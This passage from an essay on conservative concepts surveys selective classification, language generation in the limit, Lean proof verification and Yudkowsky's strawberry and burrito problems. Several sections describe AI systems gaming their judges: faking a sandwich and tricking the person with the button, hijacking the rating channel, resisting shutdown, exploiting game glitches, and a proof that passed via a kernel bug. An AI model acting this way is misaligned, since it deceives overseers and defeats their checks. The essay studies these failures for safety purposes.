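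The model clearly did the task badly, but the experiment can't show that the hull was responsible. The researchers say the task meets all three of their conditions, so any of them could explain the failure. The failure could also reflect how this particular model approached a request for simulated data.

They argue that the task lies outside the hull because no blend of textbook resistors, diodes and random noise would reproduce the real measurements. That may be true, but Balestriero and colleagues' results suggest that almost any new point in a space with that many dimensions is outside the hull, including the test images that networks classify correctly. Being outside the hull can't explain why models succeed at some new tasks and fail at others if nearly all of them are outside it. A general limit is also hard to reconcile with AI systems' proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures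 in 2026.

Kimuya and colleagues accept that a system could cross the horizon if it could consult, for example, a circuit simulator, though they would no longer call it a pure language model. People can therefore choose to impose the hull as a boundary on a conservative goal, but they can't rely on the system's limitations to enforce it.

### The price of never being wrong

A learner can also use bad examples, which rule out some of the broader rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that learn from both good and bad examples and may decline to answer. Their strategy again requires unanimity, so the classifier answers "good" or "bad" only when all the rules that fit the examples agree. If the true rule is among those allowed, the classifier's answers are never wrong.

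They proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more often. When two rules that fit the examples disagree about a case, either rule could be the true one, so any answer could be wrong. A classifier that must be certain of never erring therefore has to abstain on that case.

If there are F allowed rules and m examples, then with confidence 1 − δ the classifier answers on at least this share of instances:

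1 − (1/m) × (F × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

With 1,000 rules, the cautious classifier needs about 13,900 examples to guarantee an answer on 95% of instances, with 95% confidence. An ordinary learner, which picks any rule that fits the examples and always answers, needs only (ln F + ln(1/δ))/0.05 examples, or about 200, to be right on 95% of instances with the same confidence. The guarantee of never being wrong therefore takes about 70 times as much data. The gap widens quickly as rules are added, because the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of rules for the cautious classifier but only with its logarithm for the ordinary learner. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that their formula is close to the best possible, so a cleverer method wouldn't remove the gap.

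With infinitely many rules, there may be no useful guarantee. In one constructed case, for rules that separate good instances from bad with a straight line, the good instances lie on one arc and the bad ones on another. As with the circle, the classifier abstains on practically every new instance, however many examples it is given.

The classifier does better on data from a mixture of a few bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, where it almost always answers, given enough examples. But the bound on how often it abstains contains the factor (log m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of examples and d is the number of features. With 20 features, the exponent is 400, so the bound is useless for any amount of data people could collect.

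All this assumes that one of the allowed rules is perfect. A follow-up paper, *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011), drops that assumption and shows that, under certain conditions, a classifier that sometimes abstains can still perform as well as the best rule available. But if that rule accepts a poison, the guarantee allows the classifier to accept it too.

### Breakthroughs barely count

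These guarantees have another weakness, which matters more for novel solutions. They limit how often the learner misses or declines to judge instances from the distribution that supplied the examples. A concept can accept 99.9% of good instances from that distribution and still reject every breakthrough, because breakthroughs are very rare there.

If one good instance in a million is a breakthrough, we have to set ε below one in a million to guarantee that a box accepts at least some breakthroughs. For 20 features, the formula then requires about 267 million examples. A sample that large would already contain about 267 breakthroughs, so we would have the guarantee only after people had seen hundreds of them. If the examples come from a source that never produces breakthroughs, no sample is large enough to guarantee that the box accepts any.

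The learner can still accept some breakthroughs. A box-shaped boundary would accept one that combines familiar values in a new way, but not one that takes a feature beyond its previous range, such as a protein brighter than any in the data. The coverage figure doesn't show whether the learner would accept a particular breakthrough, because that depends on the shape of the allowed rules.

More data about the world can help with ordinary instances. Lee and colleagues give the learner a second sample, without labels, from a reference distribution that roughly covers whatever it will later meet. With this addition, it can learn any set of rules that is learnable from good and bad examples together, including the straight-line rules. It no longer promises to make no false accepts, only few errors in total. The reference distribution must also satisfy a condition for every set of instances A:

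real(A) ≤ (1/σ) × reference(A)^(1/q).

Here real(A) and reference(A) are the probabilities of A in the two distributions, and σ and q are known constants. If a kind of instance has zero probability in the reference distribution, the condition requires it to have zero probability in the real one too. The theorem therefore assumes that radically new instances don't occur, which is reasonable for many sorting tasks but not for a system built to create such instances.

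### Setting the boundary by the stakes

The right degree of caution also depends on what an error would cost. Suppose that accepting a good instance brings a gain V, accepting a bad one brings a loss L, and rejecting an instance changes nothing. If p is the probability that an instance is good, accepting it is worthwhile on average when pV is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L/(L + V).

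If the loss and the gain are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, as it might be with a poisoned sandwich, the threshold is about 0.999. At that threshold, about one in 1,000 borderline instances that a system accepts will be bad, and the harm from it will cancel the benefit of the others. As the loss grows further, the threshold approaches 1. A learner that gives some probability to every rule that fits the examples can be certain of an instance only if all those rules accept it. Requiring unanimity is therefore the limiting case, in which no gain could justify a false accept.

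The threshold can also be low. When a system proposes a molecule for a laboratory test, a bad proposal wastes the test and a good one may lead to a new drug. If the gain is ten times the loss, the system should propose any molecule whose probability of being good is above about 0.09. Most of the molecules that Swanson and colleagues tested failed, and the search was still a success. The probability should be far higher before anyone gives the same molecule to a patient. So one system may need a looser boundary for its suggestions than for its actions.

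The formula is easy to apply when p is known, but p is hardest to estimate for unfamiliar instances. Testing is one way to establish it, but showing with 95% confidence that instances of a certain kind are good at least 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and nobody has such a record for a new kind of solution. Without one, the estimate of p depends mainly on how much weight the learner gives to rules that agree on the examples but disagree elsewhere. Searching for the highest estimated p also tends to select overestimates, as protein engineers find with predicted brightness.

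The values of V and L can be just as uncertain. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that critics consider cost-based rules impractical when nobody can specify the cost of a rejection precisely. This is often true of an undiscovered cure, because people may know that its value is enormous but not whether it justifies a threshold of 0.9 or 0.99.

### Many requirements in place of one boundary

Drawing a boundary around examples means judging a new solution by whether it is similar enough to old ones. People can instead list many separate requirements for a good solution and accept any solution that meets them. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) develops a theory of this approach called Aligned-PAC, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard framework for guarantees with an ε and a δ.

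Each requirement in their framework is a proxy that consists of a loss measure, a source of test cases, and a maximum acceptable average loss. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from a large collection. Once the system meets a requirement, reducing the loss further doesn't lower this probability, so extra performance on one requirement can't make up for violating another.

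Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. People position a car slightly differently on a wide road, and a model can improve its score by predicting these variations more accurately. A model that does this well may get a better total score than another model even if it handles rare hazards much worse, because hazards make up so little of the data. A separate requirement about hazards, with its own test cases, prevents this.

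The same device partly solves the problem with breakthroughs. People can give a situation as much weight as they like, even if it is rare in ordinary data. They can also leave resemblance out of the requirements, so a drug such as NG1 has to pass tests of its effects but doesn't have to look like a known antibiotic.

Developers can check whether a system has learned more than the requirements used in training by testing it on others that they held back. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many they need. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and developers want to detect a system that exceeds the acceptable loss by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. If they draw 120 new requirements at random and try 35 test cases for each, such a system has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120.

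That takes 4,200 test cases, regardless of how many features the system has or how complex it is. The test needs so few cases because it checks one finished system, whereas a learner has to choose among all the rules that fit its data. If developers use the results to change the system, they need fresh requirements for the next test.

Passing is a weaker guarantee than making no false accepts, because each requirement concerns an average and a system can pass while still producing an occasional disaster. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the system still fails. Under certain assumptions, this method produces a system that meets all the training requirements, but they leave open how many requirements a system must be trained on before it can be expected to meet requirements it wasn't trained on.

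Their guarantees also apply only to the collection the requirements are drawn from. A thousand near-copies of one requirement add little, and a test drawn from an incomplete collection can't reveal what is missing. They suggest that an AI system could help by proposing requirements and studying failures to find gaps, but warn that it might miss the same things as the system under test.

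## Can a learner produce new instances without ever producing a wrong one?

A learner can use the closure, the instances that all the remaining rules accept, to produce new instances as well as to judge them. Suppose a learner is trying to identify a set of whole numbers and knows only that it consists of the multiples of some positive number. After seeing 12, 24 and 36, the learner can't tell whether the set is the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. But 48 belongs to all six sets, so the learner can propose it without risk of error. The same is true of 60, 72 and all other multiples of 12.

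If the correct set is the multiples of 4, a learner that keeps to multiples of 12 never produces a wrong number, but it misses two-thirds of the set, including 16. It can't safely widen its range until it sees a number such as 8, which shows that the correct set isn't the multiples of 3, 6 or 12.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model this kind of problem as a game. It starts with a list of candidate sets, each with infinitely many members. The list can be finite or countably infinite, meaning that its sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of the sets as the truth and shows its members one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every member. After each example, the learner tries to output a member that the adversary hasn't shown yet, without being told whether its outputs are right. The learner wins if,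 from some point on, every output is both new and valid.

The sets are called "languages" because the work was done with language models in mind. The members stand for valid sentences, and an output outside the set is like a hallucination.

### Producing is easier than identifying

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a harder game, in which the learner must, from some point on, name the set correctly every time. He proved that this is often impossible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a short proof, which also works on a simpler list of candidates than theirs. The simpler list contains the set of all integers and, for each s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set of all integers from −s upwards.

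The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. At some point the learner has to name "0 and up", because that will be the truth if the adversary continues forever. As soon as it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "−1 and up", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to name the next set, the adversary keeps counting upwards and the learner loses. If the learner names every set in turn, the adversary shows every integer, so the truth is the set of all integers and the learner has named the wrong set infinitely often.

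This list is easy for a learner that only has to produce members. The learner can add 1 to the largest number so far, and the result belongs to every candidate that fits the examples.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can win the production game on every countable list. Gold's game is unwinnable even for the regular languages, a simple family of patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

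### Why the algorithm prefers narrow sets

The closure sometimes contains nothing new. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each candidate is an evenly spaced sequence, such as 5, 10, 15 and so on, plus any finite collection of stray numbers. The examples so far might all be strays, so for any new number, some candidate contains all the examples but not that number. A learner that proposes only numbers found in every candidate consistent with the examples therefore can't propose anything new.

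The learner can still win by continuing the sequence that the two largest examples suggest. Suppose the truth is the multiples of 5 plus the strays 3 and 17. After seeing 5 and 17, the learner outputs 29, and if the adversary then shows 20, it outputs 23. Both are wrong. After 25 it outputs 30, and from then on it is always right, because the two largest examples will always be multiples of 5. But it can't know that it has made its last mistake, because the examples so far don't rule out another stray, such as 1,000,001.

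Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm works on any countable list. After t examples, it does the following:

1. It takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples.
2. It marks a remaining candidate as critical if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. It picks the critical candidate furthest down the list.
4. It outputs the first member of that candidate that the adversary hasn't shown.

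The critical candidates are nested, each inside the one before, so the last is the narrowest. Narrower candidates are safer. If the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 12 both fit the examples, for instance, a multiple of 12 is right in either case. A learner that stuck with the first candidate that fit the examples could keep producing wrong instances forever. If the list began with the multiples of 1, no example could rule them out.

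With the sets of multiples listed in order, the algorithm considers the multiples of 1, 2 and 3 after seeing 12, 24 and 36. The multiples of 2 are critical because they all lie inside the multiples of 1, but the multiples of 3 are not critical because not all of them lie inside the multiples of 2. The algorithm therefore outputs 2, which is a mistake if the true set is the multiples of 4. If the adversary shows 4 next, that rules out the multiples of 3, the multiples of 4 become critical, and the algorithm outputs 8. All its later outputs are multiples of 4, and it will output 16 unless the adversary shows it first.

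The algorithm succeeds because only finitely many candidates come before the truth on the list. Any of these that lacks a member of the truth drops out when the adversary shows that member. Eventually every earlier candidate that remains contains the truth, which makes the truth critical from then on. The algorithm then picks either the truth or a subset of it.

If the list of candidate sets is finite, the learner can know in advance how many examples it needs. Suppose the only candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers plus 2, 4 and 6. They share three members, so four different examples always rule one of them out. An infinite list may have no such number. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) found an algorithm for which the number of examples needed depends on the true set but not on the order of the examples. If the true set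 is the multiples of 4, and it is fourth on the learner's list, four different examples are enough. But the learner doesn't know which set is true, so it can't tell when it has seen enough.

A learner can't always succeed when the collection of candidates is uncountable. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives the exact condition for when it can. The learner doesn't need to be able to tell several candidates apart, as long as they share infinitely many new members.

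### How much of the set can the learner find?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may produce very little of the true set. Suppose the true set is all positive whole numbers and comes first on the list, followed by sets T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where Tₖ contains the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 2ᵏ. The adversary shows 1 twice, then 2, 3, 4 and so on. With almost every example the algorithm moves to a thinner set, and it outputs 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. All of these outputs are correct, but they include only 19 of the first million numbers.

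Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every valid learner must sacrifice breadth like this. The answer depends on what counts as breadth.

| What the learner must cover | Countable lists on which it can |
|---|---|
| No particular share of the truth | All |
| Every member not yet shown | Only those on which a learner can identify the truth |
| All but finitely many members | Slightly more, but not the list of all regular languages |
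| At least half of the members, counted in a fixed order | All |
| A fixed share of every large region | Some, but not all |

The second and third rows cover everything the learner would be ready to produce if the examples stopped, while the last two cover everything it outputs over an endless game.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, point out that a model can avoid hallucinating by only saying "I am a language model". They proved that full coverage is impossible on most interesting lists for a large class of learners, including those that produce text one token at a time. They then extended the result to all learners in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). A learner can eventually cover every unseen member without errors exactly when the list meets a condition that Dana Angluin published in 1980. Each candidate must have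 a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no narrower candidate inside it fully contains.

The multiples meet this condition. The number 4 by itself is a tell-tale for the multiples of 4, because the only candidates that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2 and 4. So a learner that always uses the closure will cover the whole true set once the adversary has shown enough examples.

The list of integers with different lowest numbers fails the condition, since any finite group of integers also fits a set with a lowest number. The adversary can use the same trick as before, counting upwards from 0 until the learner stops being ready to produce anything below 0, as it must in case 0 is the lowest number. Then the adversary shows −1 and repeats the process. If the true set is all integers, the learner has repeatedly left out infinitely many of them.

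Allowing the learner to miss finitely many members doesn't help much. Charikar and Pabbaraju constructed a list of regular languages on which no learner can succeed, even with this allowance and finitely many errors after the examples stop. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the allowance makes no difference if the learner must also settle on a final range of outputs, as a developer's finished model does. The list must then meet Angluin's full condition.

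Kalavasis and colleagues proved that full coverage becomes possible again, on every countable list, if the learner also sees instances from outside the truth. Gold had considered a teacher of this kind, which he called an "informant". According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the informant says whether each string belongs to the language and eventually covers every string. For burritos, the informant would have to label every possible poison, which a conservative concept was supposed to make unnecessary.

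### Finding half of everything

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked for a share of the truth instead of nearly all of it. They put its members in a fixed order and define the lower density of the outputs as

lim inf, as n → ∞, of (how many of the first n members the learner ever outputs) / n.

The "lim inf" is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows. They found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and whose lower density is at least 1/8 on every countable list. They later raised this bound to 1/2.

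No learner can guarantee that it will produce more than half of the set's members before the adversary shows them, even if it knows the set from the start. The adversary can always show the earliest member that neither side has produced, which lets it reach at least half of the members first. The learner gets no credit for those, but people already have them.

A learner can gain breadth by taking a few risks. Suppose the true set is either all the integers or every integer from some minimum up. A learner that proposes only numbers above the lowest example is always right, but it may never find a negative number, because the adversary can show −1, −2, −3 and so on first. It does better if it also guesses one number below each new low, proposing −2 when the adversary shows −1. If the set has a minimum, only one of these guesses is wrong, the one it makes when the adversary shows the minimum.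 If there is no minimum, every guess is right, and the learner finds infinitely many negative numbers.

Kleinberg and Wei's algorithms also return to wider candidates regularly, but go too wide only finitely many times. One of them guesses the truth exactly infinitely often. On some lists, however, any valid learner that works by guessing sets must also keep returning to guesses that cover almost none of the truth, so even the broadest one has to keep switching between wide and narrow guesses.

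### Gaps that an average hides

A learner's output can have a high density and still have large gaps. Suppose a learner finds every whole number except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It misses only 209 of the first million numbers, and its density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If neighbouring numbers stood for related drugs, the learner would miss whole families of drugs.

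Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measured the share of members that a learner finds in every large region. They proved that on some countable lists, every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions in which it finds almost nothing. On lists with a simpler nested structure, a learner can find half of every large region, at least when the members lie along a line.

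A stronger guarantee for one possible truth can also weaken the guarantee for others. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) gives a construction in which a learner guarantees density x if a particular candidate is the truth and density y if any other is, where x + y can't exceed 1/2. A learner that guarantees 1/2 for that candidate therefore guarantees only density 0 for the rest.

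Even the averaged guarantee depends on the order of the members. As *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains, the order determines which members count as early or important. If the order puts familiar solutions first and breakthroughs are rare, a learner could reach a density of 1/2 without finding any breakthroughs.

### Early errors, missing truths and trivial successes

A guarantee that errors eventually stop offers little safety when one error can kill someone. The general algorithm may propose any number of poisons before its errors stop, and it can't detect when they have stopped. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, with random examples, the chance that a learner can still err can fall exponentially, to at most C × e^(−cn) after n examples. But C and c depend on the unknown source of the examples, so nobody can use the formula to work out how many examples are enough.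 A learner that keeps to the closure avoids early errors, but on some lists it never has anything new to propose.

Both kinds of learner need the true set to be on the list. People could in principle list every set that a computer program can recognise, because programs can be numbered. But the general algorithm considers only one more candidate with each example, so if the true set were in position 10³⁰, the algorithm wouldn't consider it until the 10³⁰th example.

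The adversary also has to show every member eventually, including any breakthroughs, which is how the learner rules out wrong candidates. If the set is "cures for Parkinson's disease", nobody can show even one member. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) considers adversaries that show only part of the set, which is closer to the position of people who want something that doesn't exist yet.

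Finally, the basic theorems treat all new members as equally good. A learner that outputs 48, 60, 72 and so on forever meets their standard, even if someone wanted 16. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) adds a measure of usefulness by placing a hidden set of valuable mathematical statements inside a known set of formally valid ones. It examines how much of the valuable set a learner can cover while its outputs stay valid. Angluin's condition again determines when full coverage is possible, and the paper's subtitle refers to "the provable necessity of trivia" in generating valuable mathematics.

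## Can the outcome be held to a strict standard while the means are left free?

The learners in these games depend on examples because they have no other way to find out which instances are good. For some tasks, people don't need examples of success because they can test a result directly. Nobody has seen a cured Parkinson's patient, but a neurologist could examine a patient to check for a cure. A system might therefore avoid the conflict between caution and novelty if it had to meet a strict, conservative standard for the outcome but could use any means, however unfamiliar.

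### Two strawberries on a plate

In Yudkowsky's standard example of such a task, an AI system has to make two strawberries identical "down to the cellular (but not molecular) level" and put them on a plate. He describes it in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris.

The two strawberries are each ordinary, but they match cell for cell, which no existing method can achieve. Gardeners can grow genetically identical plants from runners, but the fruit will still differ in the number and arrangement of its cells. Yudkowsky chose the task because it is clearly physically possible but hard enough that the system would have to invent its own biotechnology. A conservative planner that used only the methods of growers and biologists would fail.

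The system must also do nothing else drastic. Some side effects are unavoidable, because the atoms have to come from somewhere and the equipment needs power. Yudkowsky is concerned with larger ones. The system might build other superintelligent systems to help it, prevent people from switching it off, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries, because each of these makes it more likely that the strawberries end up on the plate. He thinks getting two strawberries without such a disaster is at least 90% of the technical work of alignment.

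In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky (2016) treats specifying the outcome, such as a real strawberry rather than a plastic one, as a separate problem from making sure that the system doesn't mug someone to get it and from limiting side effects. Someone who leaves the means free is betting that a good enough standard for the outcome makes the other problems unimportant.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples helps explain why people might take that bet. Someone from the Middle Ages could understand how wet towels cool a room, but wouldn't recognise the design of a modern air conditioner as a solution. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that people can't foresee what a smarter system will do. But the medieval observer could run the machine and feel whether the room got cooler without understanding the design.

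Checking only the temperature, though, would miss anything that doesn't affect it. Cooling machines filled with chlorofluorocarbons kept rooms cool for decades before chemists realised that these gases damage the ozone layer.

### Why a strange proof does no harm

Mathematics is the best case for leaving the means free. People, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs in the programming language Lean. Lean expands each proof into elementary steps, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. The list should contain only three standard axioms. If the writer left a gap in the proof or added an assumption, that also appears in the list.

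The kernel applies the same test to a textbook proof and to one that no mathematician would have thought of, without comparing either with earlier proofs. A strict standard for the outcome therefore leaves the system free to be original. A proof is also only text, so a wrong one that fails the check does no damage.

In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had started with about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it reported progress on roughly one in eleven. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

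A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find further errors. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

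A reader who accepted only papers with Lean code would have avoided the three bad ones but also rejected nearly 400 others, many of them probably correct. So the strict standard still produces false rejects, but because nobody has formalised the results rather than because they are unfamiliar.

Even here, the kernel tests only whether a theorem follows from the axioms, and a true theorem can still have harmful uses. A Lean proof is also a computer program, which can do other things while it runs. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at 13 million lines of Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

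### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check that the statement is what people meant.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a statement, but the kernel will reject any attempted proof, so this mistake wastes effort without misleading anyone.

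A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because a system can prove it. One kind is a vacuous theorem, whose conditions nothing can meet. For example, "Every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime" is true because no such numbers exist. A system that gets credit for any accepted proof will do well on statements like this, and its proofs will be valid.

Such mistakes are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI systems. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. The researchers could confirm 398 of these mechanically, including false statements with counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. Other statements lacked a condition or simplified the original problem. Tests on corrected subsets showed that the defects had raised some reported scores and lowered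 others.

A simpler way to be misled is to assume that a paper's Lean code states its main theorem. In OpenAI's release, this was false for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard that the paper "is checked in Lean" could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

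The obvious remedy is for a person to read the statement, but some statements are very long. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that no mistake in the definitions made the statement false, but weaker evidence that no mistake made it easier to prove.

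For proofs that might be deceptive, The Lean Language Reference recommends writing the statement to be proved in a trusted environment, out of the prover's reach. A tool named comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox, checks it again outside, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual's definition of malicious code includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This procedure is a good model of a strict outcome with free means, since people fix what the system must prove and the system decides how to prove it.

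Even this arrangement has failed. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof had no visible gaps, but it relied on a bug in the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted, even when people used comparator. A second, independently written checker didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

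Lean's proof checker had a flaw that its developers didn't know about, and it accepted an AI-assisted proof because of that flaw. Proof checkers are about as reliable as any method of judging results. In the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian relays that the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the bug on July 28.

### What a good outcome can hide

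In mathematics, little else matters if the theorem is true and the proof is sound. In most tasks other things matter too, so Russell's warning about variables left out of an objective applies. The objective in the strawberry task, for example, specifies only what should be on the plate.

Suppose each extra unit of equipment halves the chance of failure. Ten units bring it down to about one in 1,000, and 20 units to about one in a million. The objective gives the system no reason to stop at ten, or to avoid taking the eleventh from a hospital. A stricter standard for the strawberries doesn't help, and might make things worse, because extra equipment becomes more valuable when the strawberries are harder to get right.

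*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes a harmless case. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal, and used a program that repeatedly varied electronic circuits and kept the ones that scored best. One circuit produced a suitable signal by acting as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating the signal itself.

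The output was right, at least in that laboratory. But the circuit was passing on a signal from the computers, which the researchers hadn't thought to measure, and it wouldn't have worked without them. So the means can matter even to people who care only about the outcome, because the means determine whether the outcome will last or happen again somewhere else.

A system can also meet the standard in a way that defeats the standard's purpose. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to play video games and is rewarded for its score. If it finds a glitch that produces very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its makers care about. More capable systems find such loopholes more easily, so making a system more capable can make the intended result less likely. Raising the target score wouldn't help, since the glitch may be the easiest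 way to reach it.

### Christiano's burrito judge

A better judge might catch these problems. In reply to Yudkowsky's burrito problem, Christiano (2016) argued that a good enough judge would make a special theory of conservative concepts unnecessary. He distinguished two hopes. One is that the system will extend the concept of a burrito from the examples as people intend, which he felt "hopeless" about. The other is that people have a process they can actually run to decide whether an object is a burrito, and that the system only has to avoid mistakes about what that process would decide.

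If people have such a judge, they can reward the system whenever the judge approves. A system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will then earn a high reward by making things that are definitely burritos, and ordinary training will teach it to avoid borderline cases because they are risky.

Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed an "inviolable physical machine" for rating burritos. The system might get good ratings by seizing control of the channel that delivers them, or it might use a poison the machine's builders didn't know about. He thought that staying close to good examples was a much simpler problem than defining a judge that could recognise every poison.

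Taylor and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, describe a similar case in which a system has to put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a person with a button report whether it is there. In state A, there is a real sandwich. In state B, there is a photograph in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button. All three reports are the same in both states. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, raises the same difficulty for a system that learns to cure cancer from webcam images of healthy patients, since people want healthy patients rather than a certain pattern of pixels.

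Taylor and colleagues suggest giving the system a goal about the state of the room. People first put a sandwich there themselves, which supplies a known good state G. The system then scores any other state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

where φ(S) is a short list of numbers that summarises the state. The closer a summary is to that of the real sandwich, the higher the score. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, it should separate A from B, because moving the camera in state B would reveal the photograph.

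In state C, the system has connected its sensors to a virtual world in which every future observation will be of a sandwich, so predictions no longer distinguish C from A. But just before the system entered the virtual world, it could still have looked and found no sandwich, so the summary φ at that moment is far from its value in A. If φ can change only slowly, it must still be far from that value in C. Taylor and colleagues say this is worth exploring but needs much more work.

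Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the dispute depends on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought the prospects were better if the judge needs to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. People could check a random 1% of the burritos and give the judge 50 times the maker's resources for each. Judging would then use half as many resources in total as making. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough but wasn't sure, and he regarded finding a strategy by which the judge reliably wins as the largest open problem in his approach.

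Random checks deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. If the judge checks 1% of burritos and catches every bad one it checks, a system loses on average by cheating when the penalty is more than 99 times the gain. But while the system learns this, 99 out of 100 bad burritos still reach someone's plate. If a bad burrito could be poisonous, people would have to check every one, so they would need a less expensive judge.

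Lean partly supports both sides. Its kernel is far less capable than the models whose proofs it checks, but it can check all of them because a proof has to contain the evidence for each of its steps. That is an even easier situation than Christiano hoped for. But a burrito contains no evidence that it is free of unknown poisons. And the kernel bug was the sort of weakness Yudkowsky had in mind, one that the builders of the judge didn't know about.

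Conservatism is therefore most useful when the judge can't detect every flaw. A burrito that closely resembles the good examples is unlikely to contain a poison the judge can't detect, while an entirely new food might. If the judge can detect every flaw, the extra caution only produces false rejects.

### Penalising side effects

A judge that looks only at the burrito will not notice what happened to the kitchen. One repair is to give the system a penalty for everything else it changes. Taylor and colleagues summarise a version by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein from 2015. People choose a few features V that describe the state of the world, and a "null policy" ∅, which for simplicity we can take to mean doing nothing. The system then compares its plan π with the null policy:

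score(π) = success at the task − λ × distance(V under π, V under ∅).

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since the system can't predict the future exactly, V has a probability distribution under each policy, and the distance measures how far apart the two distributions are. One choice is the earth mover's distance. If we think of each distribution as a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

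A cure is a very large change, so the penalty applies to what people want. Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 over the next year, and V is the number of people alive at the end of that year. If we treat the outcomes as certain, the distance is the difference between two numbers.

| Plan | People alive after a year | Distance from doing nothing | Distance from a cure that simply appeared |
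|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 99,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cure everyone cleanly | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cure everyone, but pollution kills 200 | 99,800 | 800 | 200 |

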